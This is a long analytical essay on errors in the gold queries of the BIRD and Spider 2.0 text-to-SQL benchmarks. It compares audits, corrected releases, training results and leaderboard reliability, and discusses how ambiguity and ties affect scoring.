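The advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even that small gap has a large effect. If 12 attempts get 0.8 and 4 get 1, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.087. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of −0.58 and each mistake +1.73, the same as if the correct attempts had earned 0. The modified reward may therefore have added to the damage from BIRD Train.

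It can't explain the whole effect, because the earlier version of the paper used only the plain reward and still reported leads of 8.2 to 13.9 points with Qwen3-235B. But those leads don't show whether training on BIRD Train with the plain reward makes a model worse than no training.

### Do shared conventions explain the gain?

The same four researchers corrected the training data and wrote Jin and Zhu's audit of Mini-Dev, which supplied many of the corrections in the two test sets. They used the same AI reviewer for both. A model could therefore gain points by learning the group's conventions. This objection also applied to the 600-example experiment.

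Models do pick up such conventions. The earlier version of the paper describes gold queries in the corrected training set that use LIKE, which can find a value inside a longer piece of text. One test question asks for black cards, and its gold query returns only cards whose colour is exactly "B". A search with LIKE would also find cards that are black and green, which is a reasonable reading of the question. The trained model used LIKE in 93.8% of its attempts, so it usually failed. The same habit would help on test questions whose gold queries follow the training convention.

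Li, Pourreza and colleagues measured how much conventions alone can matter. They collected pairs of BIRD questions whose gold queries are both defensible but follow opposite conventions, mostly about DISTINCT or ties. They then gave Gemini 3.8 Flash examples in its prompt and tested it on 120 questions from these pairs and 151 other counting questions whose wording leaves the convention open.

| Examples in the prompt | Questions from the pairs | Other counting questions |
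|---|---|---|
| Same convention as the gold query | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| A mix of both | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| No examples | 58.3% | 66.2% |
| Opposite convention | 53.3% | 40.4% |

Conventions can therefore change accuracy by 13 to 30 points when the examples all follow one convention or all follow the other. BIRD Train mixes conventions, and the gap between consistent and mixed examples is only six or seven points. The questions were also chosen because their wording is open to interpretation, so the effect on a whole test set should be smaller. But thousands of training examples may affect a model's output more than 17 or so examples in a prompt. An effect of a few points seems plausible, and would be a substantial part of Kimi-K2.6's gain of 5.0 to 7.2 points.

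Qwen3-235B's 16-point lead on Arcwise-Plat-SQL is harder to explain by shared conventions. Sixteen points is about 80 questions, and only about 80 of the 498 gold queries in that test set differ from BIRD's originals. If shared conventions helped only on the corrected queries, they would have to make the difference on every one to produce the whole lead. They could also have helped on other questions, since some of the unchanged gold queries may already have followed the group's conventions.

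Spider 2.0 is a better test because a different team wrote its questions and gold queries, so a lead there can't come from the Illinois group correcting its training and test data in the same way. The 14-point lead on Spider 2.0-Snow is about 77 questions, too many for chance to explain. The lead on the SQLite questions is less certain because it is only about 16 questions.

But Spider 2.0-Snow itself had an error rate of 62.8% in the audit. Suppose a third of the gold results are wrong. If both models match those wrong results equally often, a 14-point lead overall means a 21-point lead on the sound questions, so the overall lead would understate the benefit. The errors could account for the whole lead only if the model trained on BIRD-Platinum matched the wrong results 42 points more often than the other model. It's hard to see why training on careful corrections would have that effect.

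The Spider 2.0 results therefore make it unlikely that the benefit comes only from shared conventions, but they don't show how much those conventions contribute to the gain on the corrected BIRD test sets. The leads also combine two effects, the improvement from training on BIRD-Platinum and the harm from training on BIRD Train. If a model learns from BIRD Train to leave out DISTINCT, for example, it will lose points on Spider 2.0 as well.

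The Google team's training experiment avoids the objection because the Illinois group corrected neither the training data nor the test. Li, Pourreza and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the 5,648 examples left after their clean-up and, separately, on 5,648 random examples from the same pool. The model trained on the cleaned examples scored 2.6 points higher on BIRD's original development set, averaged over four passes through the data. They did one run for each dataset, and scores vary by about 1.3 points between runs, but the cleaned-data model scored higher after every pass.

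This gain is much smaller than those from BIRD-Platinum. The test set still has faults, which can hide an improvement, and the model learned by imitating gold queries rather than from rewards. The Google team also deleted faulty examples instead of repairing them. This helped somewhat, but nobody has compared deletion directly with repair.

### Systems trained on the uncorrected data

According to Zhu and colleagues, every earlier text-to-SQL system they reviewed that learned from execution rewards was trained at least partly on BIRD Train, and nobody had fully checked the quality of that data. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 was trained on it together with Spider and synthetic examples. Databricks trained the system in *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) only on BIRD. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which came out after BIRD-Platinum, still describes a system trained on 6,601 questions from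 BIRD Train.

The data also affects systems that don't use this kind of training. Contextual-SQL's developers trained its reward model on all of BIRD Train, which supports the earlier suspicion that the model gives higher scores to queries that follow the annotators' habits.

Zhu and colleagues argue that faulty data limited the earlier systems. Thinking Machines makes the stronger claim that annotation errors are the binding constraint. Comparisons within one model support the first claim. The older systems' scores add little support, because most of those systems used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi-K2.6.

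Developers who test on BIRD's original development set may not notice the problem. In the Google experiment, training on the random, uncorrected examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on that set from 46.5% to as much as 52.3%. Even a training set that deliberately kept every example the team considered faulty raised it to 51.4%.

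## Corrected releases and what a score on each means

BIRD's maintainers have revised their development set twice, and independent teams have made five other corrected versions of all or part of it. Scores on different versions can't be compared directly. The official leaderboard instead ranks systems on a hidden test set, and the maintainers didn't mention correcting that set in either of their announcements.

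### BIRD's own corrections

BIRD's maintainers began asking users to report wrong gold queries in June 2023, soon after the paper came out, and released a cleaner development set on 25 September. They write on their website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that they checked every example and fixed all the errors they found. On the new set, ChatGPT's score rose from 37.22% to 42.24%, and GPT-4's from 46.35% to 49.15%.

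The website doesn't give the number of changed examples, but if ChatGPT wrote the same queries both times, its gain of 77 questions means the maintainers changed at least 77. Many faults remained. Nine months later the maintainers released Mini-Dev and described its 500 examples as high-quality, but the Illinois audit found faults in 263 of them.

The second revision came on 6 November 2025. According to the release notes from BIRD (2025), a team led by five PhD researchers reviewed the whole development set with help from industry engineers and master's students. They reworded questions, corrected evidence and repaired gold queries. In the notes, BIRD thanks Arcwise and several GitHub users for their reports but doesn't answer any audit point by point. BIRD calls ambiguity an inherent feature of natural language and promises a new setting in which systems can ask for clarification. That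 is a fair reply to complaints about vague questions, but it doesn't address wrong joins.

The notes give no count of changes either. *SALUS* compared the new release with an earlier copy of the development set and found 475 changed gold queries, 31% of the total. Some of the new queries return the same result as the old ones, and others answer a reworded question, so 475 is not the number of errors fixed. In 109 cases the question and evidence were unchanged but the result was different, and the researchers judged the old query wrong in all 109.

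The revision seems to have barely lowered the error rate. *SALUS* found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 examples, and 47 of them were unchanged in the new release. *SALUS* then judged the revised versions of the same 200 examples. The paper doesn't give the new number of errors, but its accuracy figures for the checker imply 69. If so, another 22 examples were faulty after the revision. Some may be failed repairs and others new mistakes, or the judges may have been stricter the second time. For the whole development set, *SALUS* estimates an error rate of 39% before the revision and 37% after it, each with a margin of about six points.

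The sample entry in the release notes illustrates the difficulty. Its question asks for the characteristics of the school with the highest free-meal rate in one county, "including" four things, such as the grades it serves. The gold query returns ten columns, among them the school's total enrolment, so a system that returned only the four things named in the question would fail.

### Independent versions

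Arcwise's 2024 corrections and the later Illinois audit led to two versions of Mini-Dev. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* reports that Arcwise-Plat-SQL changes 80 gold queries but leaves the questions and evidence unchanged, and that Arcwise-Plat-Full changes 132 gold queries.

The second number is higher because correcting faulty evidence also requires changing the gold queries that follow it. A system that follows the question and ignores such evidence can therefore fail on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and pass on Arcwise-Plat-Full.

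The score gap between the two versions varies by system. Based on the leads the paper reports, OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-5.2 scores about 83% on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 88% on Arcwise-Plat-Full. The Kimi-K2.6 model trained on BIRD-Platinum rises only from 91.4% to 93.8%.

BIRD-clear covers the whole development set. In *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten graduate students check the older release over 15 days, with a cross-review and a final inspection, and they corrected 412 examples. They left misleading evidence alone unless it made the question ambiguous. They also kept any gold query that returned the right result, even if they had written a better one, so BIRD-clear still contains gold queries that are right only by coincidence.

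It also still penalises harmless differences in format. One question asks for the highest bilirubin level on record and the patient's ID, sex and birthday. The gold query puts the bilirubin level in the first column, but Wang and colleagues' own system, MCI-SQL, puts it in the last. They count this as the system's error.

| Version | Examples covered | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, September 2023 | 1,534 | No count published |
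| BIRD, November 2025 | 1,534 | 475 gold queries, and some questions and evidence |
| Arcwise, 2024 | 498 | 161 examples |
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL | 498 | 80 gold queries |
| Arcwise-Plat-Full | 498 | 132 gold queries, 88 questions, 97 evidence notes |
| Hu and colleagues, January 2026 | 1,534 | 259 gold queries |
| BIRD-clear, March 2026 | 1,534 | 412 examples |

### The same systems on different versions

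When MCI-SQL writes a single query per question, it scores 72.03% on the original development set and 77.70% on BIRD-clear. The whole gain comes from the 412 corrected examples, where it gets 87 more questions right and its accuracy rises from 44.66% to 65.78%. On the other 1,122 examples it scores 82.08%. Even after correction, the 412 examples are harder for the system than the rest, perhaps because annotators also make more mistakes on difficult questions.

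Wang and colleagues also tested the small model Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B. *Memo-SQL* (2026) reports scores for two systems on the original development set and on BIRD's own revision. Both systems use Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B in this table.

| System | Corrected version | Score on the original | Score on the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI-SQL | BIRD-clear | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B | BIRD-clear | 68.7% (calculated) | 69.2% |
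| Memo-SQL | BIRD, November 2025 | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Alpha-SQL | BIRD, November 2025 | 68.2% | 67.2% |

MCI-SQL's lead over the Arctic model grows from about three points to more than eight on BIRD-clear. The Arctic model was trained partly on BIRD Train, so it may repeat annotators' mistakes that no longer earn points. But MCI-SQL's developers also made the corrections, after noticing the errors while evaluating their system. If they looked most closely at the questions it had failed, they would have found more of the errors that lowered its score than of those that lowered other systems' scores.

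BIRD's own revision swaps the order of Memo-SQL and Alpha-SQL. Alpha-SQL leads by about 9 questions on the original set, and Memo-SQL leads by about 20 on the revised one. *Memo-SQL* presents this as evidence that its system is more robust, but both leads are small, and the order changes the other way with another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. With that model, Memo-SQL leads by half a point on the original set and trails by a tenth of a point on the revised one.

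Alpha-SQL's score rose 13 points when the Illinois team corrected a sample of 100 examples, but fell one point on the official revision. The two tests used different questions and probably different models, but the results are consistent with *SALUS*, which found that the official revision left most of the errors in place.

### The leaderboard and the hidden test set

In mid-2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% on BIRD. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh at about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%. Google had released neither the system nor a paper about it. The Decoder doesn't specify whether the 80.04% belongs to BIRD's overall ranking or its separate ranking of single trained models, where Google Cloud had earlier reported a leading score of 76.13%. In October 2026, *SALUS* still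 described the leading BIRD scores only as above 80%, so Gemini-SQL2 was probably at or near the top.

If a fifth of the hidden gold queries return wrong results, a perfect system would score 80%. Only BIRD's team can read these queries, so the evidence about them is indirect.

*SALUS* compared the order of the 30 leading systems on the development set and the test set. About 83% of pairs are in the same order on both (a Kendall's tau of 0.664). The researchers calculated that only about 70% would be if faulty examples had scrambled the development ranking and the test set were clean. The higher agreement suggests that matching the same annotators' habits raises scores on both sets. The researchers acknowledge that the gap could also arise because their calculation overstates the scrambling. They assumed the worst case, in which correcting a faulty example moves two systems' scores in opposite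 directions.

In the scores published in BIRD's release notes, 13 of 16 models did better on the test set than on the revised development set, but the average difference was only 1.6 points. If the test set had far fewer errors, the difference would probably be larger, unless its questions were also harder.

*SALUS* also estimates that faulty examples could account for any lead of less than 5.09 points on the development set. By this standard, the top system there can't be reliably ranked above the next 20. Gemini-SQL2 leads GPT-5.5-xhigh by more than that, about seven points, but the estimate assumes that corrections help either system at random. When the Illinois team re-scored systems, corrections consistently helped some more than others, and the gap between Contextual-SQL and CHESS changed by 21 points. Gemini-SQL2's lead could therefore still come partly from faulty examples.

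### How people scored 92.96%

The leaderboard also lists a human score of 92.96%, which Google Cloud treats as the target. BIRD's own SQL annotators set that score, so it doesn't necessarily mean that few of the test set's gold queries are wrong.

Li and colleagues divided the data into ten batches. The first eight became the training and development sets, and the annotators learned from them as experts corrected their mistakes. The last two became the test set, which the annotators first answered without help, as an examination. They and the experts then settled the gold queries through another double-blind round and discussion. The human score is the share of examination answers that matched the eventual gold results, which was 72.37% without the evidence notes.

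People could match 93% of the gold results even if about half of the examples are faulty, partly because many faults don't affect the match. Arcwise-Plat-SQL needed new gold queries for only 16% of its examples. In the other faulty examples, a person who follows the question and evidence as written can usually arrive at the gold result.

This can't be the whole explanation if the test set resembles Mini-Dev. Suppose 16% of the test set's gold results are wrong. The annotators failed to match only 7% of all gold results, so they would have matched a wrong one on at least 9% of the questions, repeating more than half of the gold queries' mistakes.

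Repetition on that scale is plausible because the same group wrote both the examination answers and the gold queries. An annotator who misread a column description in the examination would probably misread it again in the next round, and a second annotator could share the misreading, as with the rtype column. The annotators had also spent eight batches learning which kinds of query the experts preferred, so they knew conventions that an outside expert would have to guess.

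Another possibility is that the test set is cleaner, since the annotators had more practice by then and the team had designed new databases for it. However, the models scored similarly on the test and development sets, which gives little support to the idea that the test set is much cleaner.

Shared origins and harmless faults are together enough to explain the human score. The score measures how consistently BIRD's annotators answered, and outside experts who were better at SQL could score lower. It is therefore a weak basis for claiming that a model trained on BIRD-Platinum has reached human level. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's score on Arcwise-Plat with the annotators' score on the hidden test set, which has different questions and uncorrected gold queries. They call the human figure a proxy, and they didn't test people on Arcwise-Plat.

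### Spider 2.0 and changing data

Spider 2.0's maintainers updated the gold queries for Spider 2.0-Snow on 29 October 2025, according to Jin and Zhu. In their notice, Lei and colleagues describe the update as a repair of the evaluation suite that made scores "more accurate and stable", but don't say how many examples changed. They also recalculated the affected leaderboard scores. By May 2026, they listed a system called Native mini first, with 90.31%.

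That score is surprisingly high for a benchmark where the Illinois audit found faults in 62.8% of the public examples. One reason may be lenient scoring. Spider 2.0-Snow has 1,544 gold result files for 547 questions, which suggests that many questions have several accepted results. Developers can also tune their systems to the gold answers that Lei and colleagues released in December 2024 for self-evaluation.

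Even a correct gold query can become a problem, because much of the data is live. The scoring program compares a system's result with a stored one, and the stored result may be out of date. In May 2026, the company Emergence AI, which builds its own text-to-SQL system, examined 32 questions on which its result had not exactly matched the gold result. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* blames the benchmark for 28 of them:

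| Cause | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 | A count of users had risen from 465 to 467 |
| Database engines differ | 5 | Snowflake lacks a statistical function that BigQuery offers |
| The database was unavailable | 3 | The provider had withdrawn access to road data |
| The system's query was wrong | 4 | The system converted a threshold incorrectly |

The engine differences arise because Spider 2.0-Snow inherited many questions from BigQuery, Google's cloud database. For example, the two engines can treat a number at the edge of a range differently and so return different counts.

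Emergence AI has an interest in blaming the benchmark, and some of its classifications are generous. One of the 20 cases it classifies as changed data has the same rows in a different order, and another concerns blockchain data that was never in the Snowflake version. But changes such as 465 to 467 are hard to explain as reasoning errors. In the notes to *Spider2-E*, its corrected version of the benchmark, the company also reports that some original gold items can no longer be reproduced on Snowflake's live data.

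Changing data also affects comparisons between systems, since a newer system can lose points only because it ran later. Developers submit results, not queries, so a system that ran in 2024 may have matched a stored count that it would miss today.

Spider2-E cuts the benchmark from 547 questions to 524. The 23 removed match the number of its own system's failures that Emergence AI attributed to changed data and unavailable databases. Removing those questions is certain to raise that system's score, while a rival that had matched some of the stored results would lose those points. The new version also rejects queries with the answer written into them, which the company had found in one of its system's four wrong queries. Further changes to the live data could still make other stored results out of date. Testing on a fixed copy of the data, as Emergence AI recommends, would prevent this.

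## Why the audits report different error rates

Estimates of the share of wrong gold queries in BIRD's development set range from 7% to 41%. The auditors examined different samples, checked them with different levels of care and disagreed about what counts as an error.

| Audit | Examples | Who judged | What counted as a fault | Any fault | Wrong gold query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2022 | 240 from Spider Dev, random | Two of the researchers | Wrong result, including a mishandled tie | – | 25% |
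| Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023 | 98 from Spider Dev that two systems failed | Both authors | Query wrong on every reasonable reading | – | 33% |
| Wretblad and colleagues, 2024 | All 106 on BIRD's financial database | Two of the authors | Any error, including spelling | 49% | 21% |
| Wretblad and colleagues, 2024 | 80 from four other BIRD databases | The same two | The same | 34% | 21% |
| Arcwise, 2024 | 498 in BIRD Mini-Dev | The company's SQL experts | Fault in question, evidence or gold query | 32% | – |
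| *NL2SQL-BUGs*, 2025 | 1,534 in BIRD Dev | Language models searched for errors | Query that doesn't match the question | – | 7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 1,534 in BIRD Dev | Three models, then experts on 341 | Wrong gold query | – | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 1,534 in BIRD Dev | Ten graduate students | Mismatch between question, evidence and query | 27% | – |
| *SALUS*, 2026 | 200 from BIRD Dev, random | Two PhD students and two professors | Wrong gold query | – | 34% |
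| Jin and Zhu, 2026 | 100 from BIRD Dev, random | The authors, with an AI reviewer | Four types of fault, including ambiguity | 48% | 41% |
| Jin and Zhu, 2026 | 498 in BIRD Mini-Dev | The same | The same | 53% | 16% or 27% |
| Jin and Zhu, 2026 | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | The same | The same | 63% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | About 2,500 from BIRD Train, random | SQL experts, with an AI reviewer | Any failure on a checklist | 61% | 52% |

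### What counts as a fault

The 49% error rate for the financial database and the 53% rate for Mini-Dev are based on different definitions of an error, so the first does not confirm the second. Wretblad and colleagues counted spelling mistakes and stray capital letters, which fall under none of Jin and Zhu's four error types. Of the 52 faulty financial examples, 30 had a faulty question but a correct gold query. Without those 30, the rate drops to 21%.

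How an audit treats ties can also change its error rate substantially. In BIRD Dev, 255 gold queries (17%) use LIMIT 1, which returns only one row even when several tie. Counting every such query as an error could add up to 17 points to the rate. But when Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote the gold queries that were open to ties, only about 48 of the 1,534 gold queries in BIRD Dev gave a different result, so counting only wrong results would add about three points.

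### Which examples, and how closely people read them

The error rate depends on which questions an audit samples. On Spider, it is 33% among questions that two good systems failed and 25% in a random sample. BIRD Train has a higher error rate than BIRD Dev, perhaps because BIRD's maintainers cleaned the development set in 2023 but did not announce a similar cleaning of the training set.

Spider 2.0-Snow has the highest error rate, 63%, but its gold queries average 162 tokens, about five times as many as BIRD's. If faults were as common per token as in Mini-Dev, about 98% of its examples would be faulty. The comparison is rough, because many faults are in the question rather than the query and the audit will have missed some of Spider 2.0-Snow's faults, but it suggests that the benchmark's annotators were not careless.

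Much of the spread within BIRD Dev comes from how thoroughly each audit checked the queries. The lowest figure, 7%, comes from a search by language models. Hu and colleagues reported 17%, but their experts read only the 341 gold queries that three models had failed to approve. The two highest figures, 34% and 41%, come from people who worked through random samples. These two figures are compatible, given their margins of error of about seven and ten points.

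The audit by Wang and colleagues is an exception to this pattern. Their ten students read the whole development set, at about ten examples per student per day, but corrected only 27% of the examples. Their rules for correction were more lenient.

### Three error rates for Mini-Dev

The Illinois team's work on Mini-Dev gives three different rates for the same 498 examples.

| What is counted | Examples | Share |
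|---|---|---|
| Gold queries changed, with question and evidence left as written | 80 | 16.1% |
| Gold queries changed, with question and evidence also corrected | 132 | 26.5% |
| Examples with any fault | 263 | 52.8% |

The first two rows describe Arcwise-Plat-SQL and Arcwise-Plat-Full, the team's two corrected versions. It is unclear whether the changes are counted from BIRD's original data or from Arcwise's earlier corrections. The table caption in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* mentions only Mini-Dev, but the paper's description of its test sets says the team fixed additional errors in Arcwise's version. Jin and Zhu also describe the two versions as extensions of Arcwise's work.

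The figures mostly suggest that the team counted its changes from the original data rather than from Arcwise's version. The team found only 102 faulty examples that Arcwise had missed, so 132 changes on top of Arcwise's version would mean rewriting at least 30 gold queries in examples that Arcwise had already reviewed and marked. In Arcwise-Plat-Full, the team changed 18% of the questions and 19% of the evidence notes, close to the 19% and 17% it had changed in its random sample of 100 uncorrected examples. If the count left out Arcwise's changes, these percentages would probably be lower.

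However, the team changed 41% of the gold queries in that random sample, far more than 26.5%, and the gap is too large to be chance. It would make sense if the 132 left out gold queries that Arcwise had already fixed, but the team may also have repaired the examples differently. If a question is vague, an auditor can reword it to fit the gold query, or choose another reading and rewrite both the question and the query. Only the second repair adds to the count of "wrong" gold queries. The original data is still the likelier baseline, but confirming that would require comparing the files.

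### Three standards for a gold query

Auditors tend to mix three standards when calculating these rates. A gold query is faithful if it follows the question and evidence as written. It is factually right if its answer is also true of the subject, whether or not the evidence is accurate. It is undisputed if no other reasonable reading of the question would give a different answer.

| Gold query | Faithful? | Factually right? | Undisputed? |
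|---|---|---|---|
| Counts Leeds stadiums without DISTINCT | No | No | No |
| Counts kindergarten in "grades 1 through 12", as the evidence instructs | Yes | No | No |
| Returns "Ford" when "Ford Motor Company" would also do | Yes | Yes | No |

The 16.1% is roughly the share of gold queries that are not faithful. The 52.8% combines all three standards and adds faults outside the gold query. In Jin and Zhu's audit, 28 faulty examples involve a false belief about the subject and 78 involve ambiguity. Removing both groups would still leave at least 157 faulty examples (32%), close to the 34% in *SALUS*. So different definitions alone could explain much of the gap between 34% and 53%.

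A query can't always be faithful to both the question and its evidence note, because some notes contradict their questions, like the note for the question about directors of "at least 10 movies".

### Does "grades 1 through 12" include kindergarten?

BIRD's question 46 asks which state special schools have the most enrollees "from grades 1 through 12". The evidence equates those grades with K-12, so the gold query sorts the schools by the "Enrollment (K-12)" column.

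The gold query can return the wrong school because K-12 includes kindergarten, as Jin and Zhu confirmed on Wikipedia. Suppose one school has 300 pupils in grades 1 to 12 and 60 in kindergarten, and another has 340 in grades 1 to 12 and none in kindergarten. The gold query picks the first school, although the second has more pupils in the grades the question names.

The gold query can be defended because the annotator followed the evidence, as would any system that read it. BIRD supplies evidence so that systems don't have to infer what a term means. A system that overrides the evidence, even with a more accurate definition, is answering a different question from the one it received.

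The Illinois team has given two diagnoses of the example. Jin and Zhu list it as an error of domain knowledge, but Zhu and colleagues describe the question as a bad phrasing of an intended K-12 criterion. Both corrected versions keep the K-12 column, and Arcwise-Plat-Full rewords the question to match it and deletes the evidence note as redundant. The team changed the gold query only because it could return school districts as well as schools. The second diagnosis seems right, since the evidence is false and the gold query is a correct response to it.

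### How old is the patient?

For questions about patients' ages, the evidence gives a formula that subtracts the year of birth from the current year. The formula adds a year to the age of anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. Someone born on 20 December 1950 is 39 on 1 March 1990, but the formula gives 40. This error can move a patient across a threshold such as "under 40". Jin and Zhu count nine such questions as faulty, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition of age as the number of complete years since birth.

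The gold query is easier to defend here than for K-12. The evidence prescribes a rough but common calculation more than it misstates what a word means. An analyst whose manager asked for ages by that formula would use it, perhaps with a comment. But the questions ask for an age, the database has full birth dates, and a hospital that relied on the result would have some patients' ages wrong.

Zhu and colleagues took the opposite position in a similar case. A trained model wrote "less than 5" for "sodium-free" although the evidence defined it as zero, and they counted this as a failure to use the evidence. Yet under US food-labelling rules, "sodium-free" means less than 5 milligrams per serving, so the model's version was closer to the official definition. It's hard to see why official definitions should override the evidence for ages but not for sodium.

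Faithfulness to the note is the fairer scoring standard in both cases, because every system receives the same note. A benchmark that contains false definitions still needs repair, but the evidence should be corrected first.

### Which row is "the" highest?

If two stadiums tie for the highest average attendance, a gold query with LIMIT 1 returns only one of them.

The singular "the stadium" supports the gold query, which returns only one of the two tied stadiums, and a user who wants one name for a headline may be happy with either. But both stadiums fit the description equally well, and people in Zhong and colleagues' 2022 study preferred to see every tied row. Some questions have clearer wording. One in BIRD Train asks for "the movies with the most ratings", so a gold query that can return only one movie is hard to defend.

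Zhu and colleagues treat ties in two ways within one paper. In BIRD-Platinum, they list the use of LIMIT 1 for a question about an extreme value as an error in the gold query. In analyzing their own model's failures, they classify the handling of ties as an ambiguity, one of the things a question can leave "open to reading".

Another objection to LIMIT 1 reference queries doesn't depend on what the user wants. SQL doesn't specify the order of tied rows, so if there is a tie for first place, two systems could both adopt the annotator's reading and one could still fail. The LIMIT 1 result is then a bad reference even on that reading, but no system's score suffers when the data contains no tie.

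### Faults that don't change the result

For BIRD-clear, Wang and colleagues kept any gold query if correcting it would not change its result, because the benchmark scores results rather than logic.

Jin and Zhu count a logical fault even if it is harmless on the current data, such as a BETWEEN that wrongly includes its limits when no row lies on either. They count an ambiguity only if the competing readings give different results on the database. Their 53% error rate therefore includes some faults that can't lower a system's score.

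Harmless rewrites can't explain the 52% error rate for BIRD Train, because Zhu and colleagues accepted a corrected query only after an automatic test showed that its result differed from the original's. If the results matched, the example went back for revision. Some results will have changed because the experts also reworded the question.

Wang and colleagues' rule suits ordinary scoring, where only the result matters. It is less suitable when somebody uses the text of the gold query, for example as a worked example in a prompt or as the reference for an equivalence checker like SpotIt. A hidden fault in the query then matters even if the data never changes.

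### How often do judges agree?

If two experts often disagree about whether a gold query is wrong, no single error rate means much. The most helpful figure would be how often two people agree before discussing their judgments, but few teams have published it. Neither Wretblad and colleagues nor Jin and Zhu report it with their results.

The published figures mostly count disagreements that remained after discussion. Pourreza and Rafiei were left with four disputes in 102 questions, mainly because the disputed questions were ambiguous. A third person had to settle two corrections in the 600-example experiment, and five of about 2,500 BIRD-Platinum examples (0.2%) went to a panel. These low numbers show that colleagues can persuade each other, but a stranger might still reach a different verdict.

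Mini-Dev allows a better test because two teams judged the same examples. Arcwise's list and the Illinois team's list of confirmed flags share 138 faulty examples, and 247 examples are on neither list. The two reviews agree on 385 of 498 examples, or 77%. Marking the same numbers of examples at random would give 51% agreement, so the reviews are about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

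Most of the disagreement is over 90 examples that appear only on the Illinois list. Another 23 appear only on Arcwise's, and the Illinois team later accepted those too. The lists seem to differ more because the teams overlooked examples than because they disagreed on principles, although Arcwise might have rejected some of the 90 if it had seen them.

### Accepting several gold queries

For disputed cases, Pourreza and Rafiei propose that a benchmark store several gold queries, one for each valid interpretation. This works well for the car makers' names, since with two gold queries a system would get the point for either "Ford" or "Ford Motor Company".

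When a question is ambiguous in more than one way, the number of possible readings multiplies. In the question about the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, the answer could be a driver's name or number, and the race could be any single year's or all of them together. If the database had ten such races, there would be 2 × 11 = 22 gold queries, one for each reading. Someone would have to write and check them all, and a wrong query would have 22 chances to match by coincidence.

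A rule can sometimes replace the list, like the one Zhu and colleagues use for "any two papers". Hou and colleagues also call for more flexible evaluation methods.

Extra gold queries don't help with K-12 or patients' ages unless the maintainers accept a false answer alongside a true one. As Pourreza and Rafiei point out, outsiders also can't add them where they would matter most, because the official rankings depend on hidden test sets.

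### Rewriting the question

Most people correcting the benchmarks have preferred to reword the question until only one answer fits. This keeps scoring simple, but ambiguity is hard to remove. Zhu and colleagues examined the questions that their best model still failed on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. They attributed 20 of the 30 failures on Arcwise-Plat-Full to ambiguity, even though its questions had already been cleaned up. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county, and "single-bonded molecules" could mean molecules with at least one single bond or with only single bonds.

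Counting those 20 answers as right would raise the model's score from about 94% to 98%. However, the researchers were judging their own model, and they assumed that every gold query was correct. That assumption is doubtful in places. For example, one question asks for a ratio of inpatients to outpatients, but the gold query returns a percentage. The researchers call the question ambiguous, but an auditor could as easily call the gold query wrong.

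Wretblad and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that real users ask vague questions too. Zhu and colleagues likewise defend Arcwise-Plat-SQL as the more realistic of their two versions because it keeps the original wording.

The objection is a good reason to keep vague questions, but not to score them against a single hidden interpretation, since a system on BIRD can't ask what the user meant. Annotators wrote BIRD's vague questions for a dataset, rather than because they needed an answer. Wretblad and colleagues note that the resulting mix may favour systems that are good at handling the most common kind of fault.

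### Labelling the ambiguous questions

Wretblad and colleagues propose labeling each example with the kind of noise it contains. Developers could then see whether a system fails because it writes bad SQL or because it reads vague questions differently from the annotator.

Adding labels would take less work than the alternatives, since auditors already sort the faults they find. Setting aside the 78 ambiguous examples in Mini-Dev would leave 420, and the margin of error for a score of 80% would grow only from about 3.5 to 3.8 points. The labels would be as debatable as the verdicts they are based on, as the ratio question shows, and someone would still have to decide how to score the labeled examples.

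The labelled questions would suit the setting that BIRD (2025) promises, in which systems can ask for clarification. A system could then earn the point by asking whether "Fresno" means the city or the county, rather than by guessing correctly.
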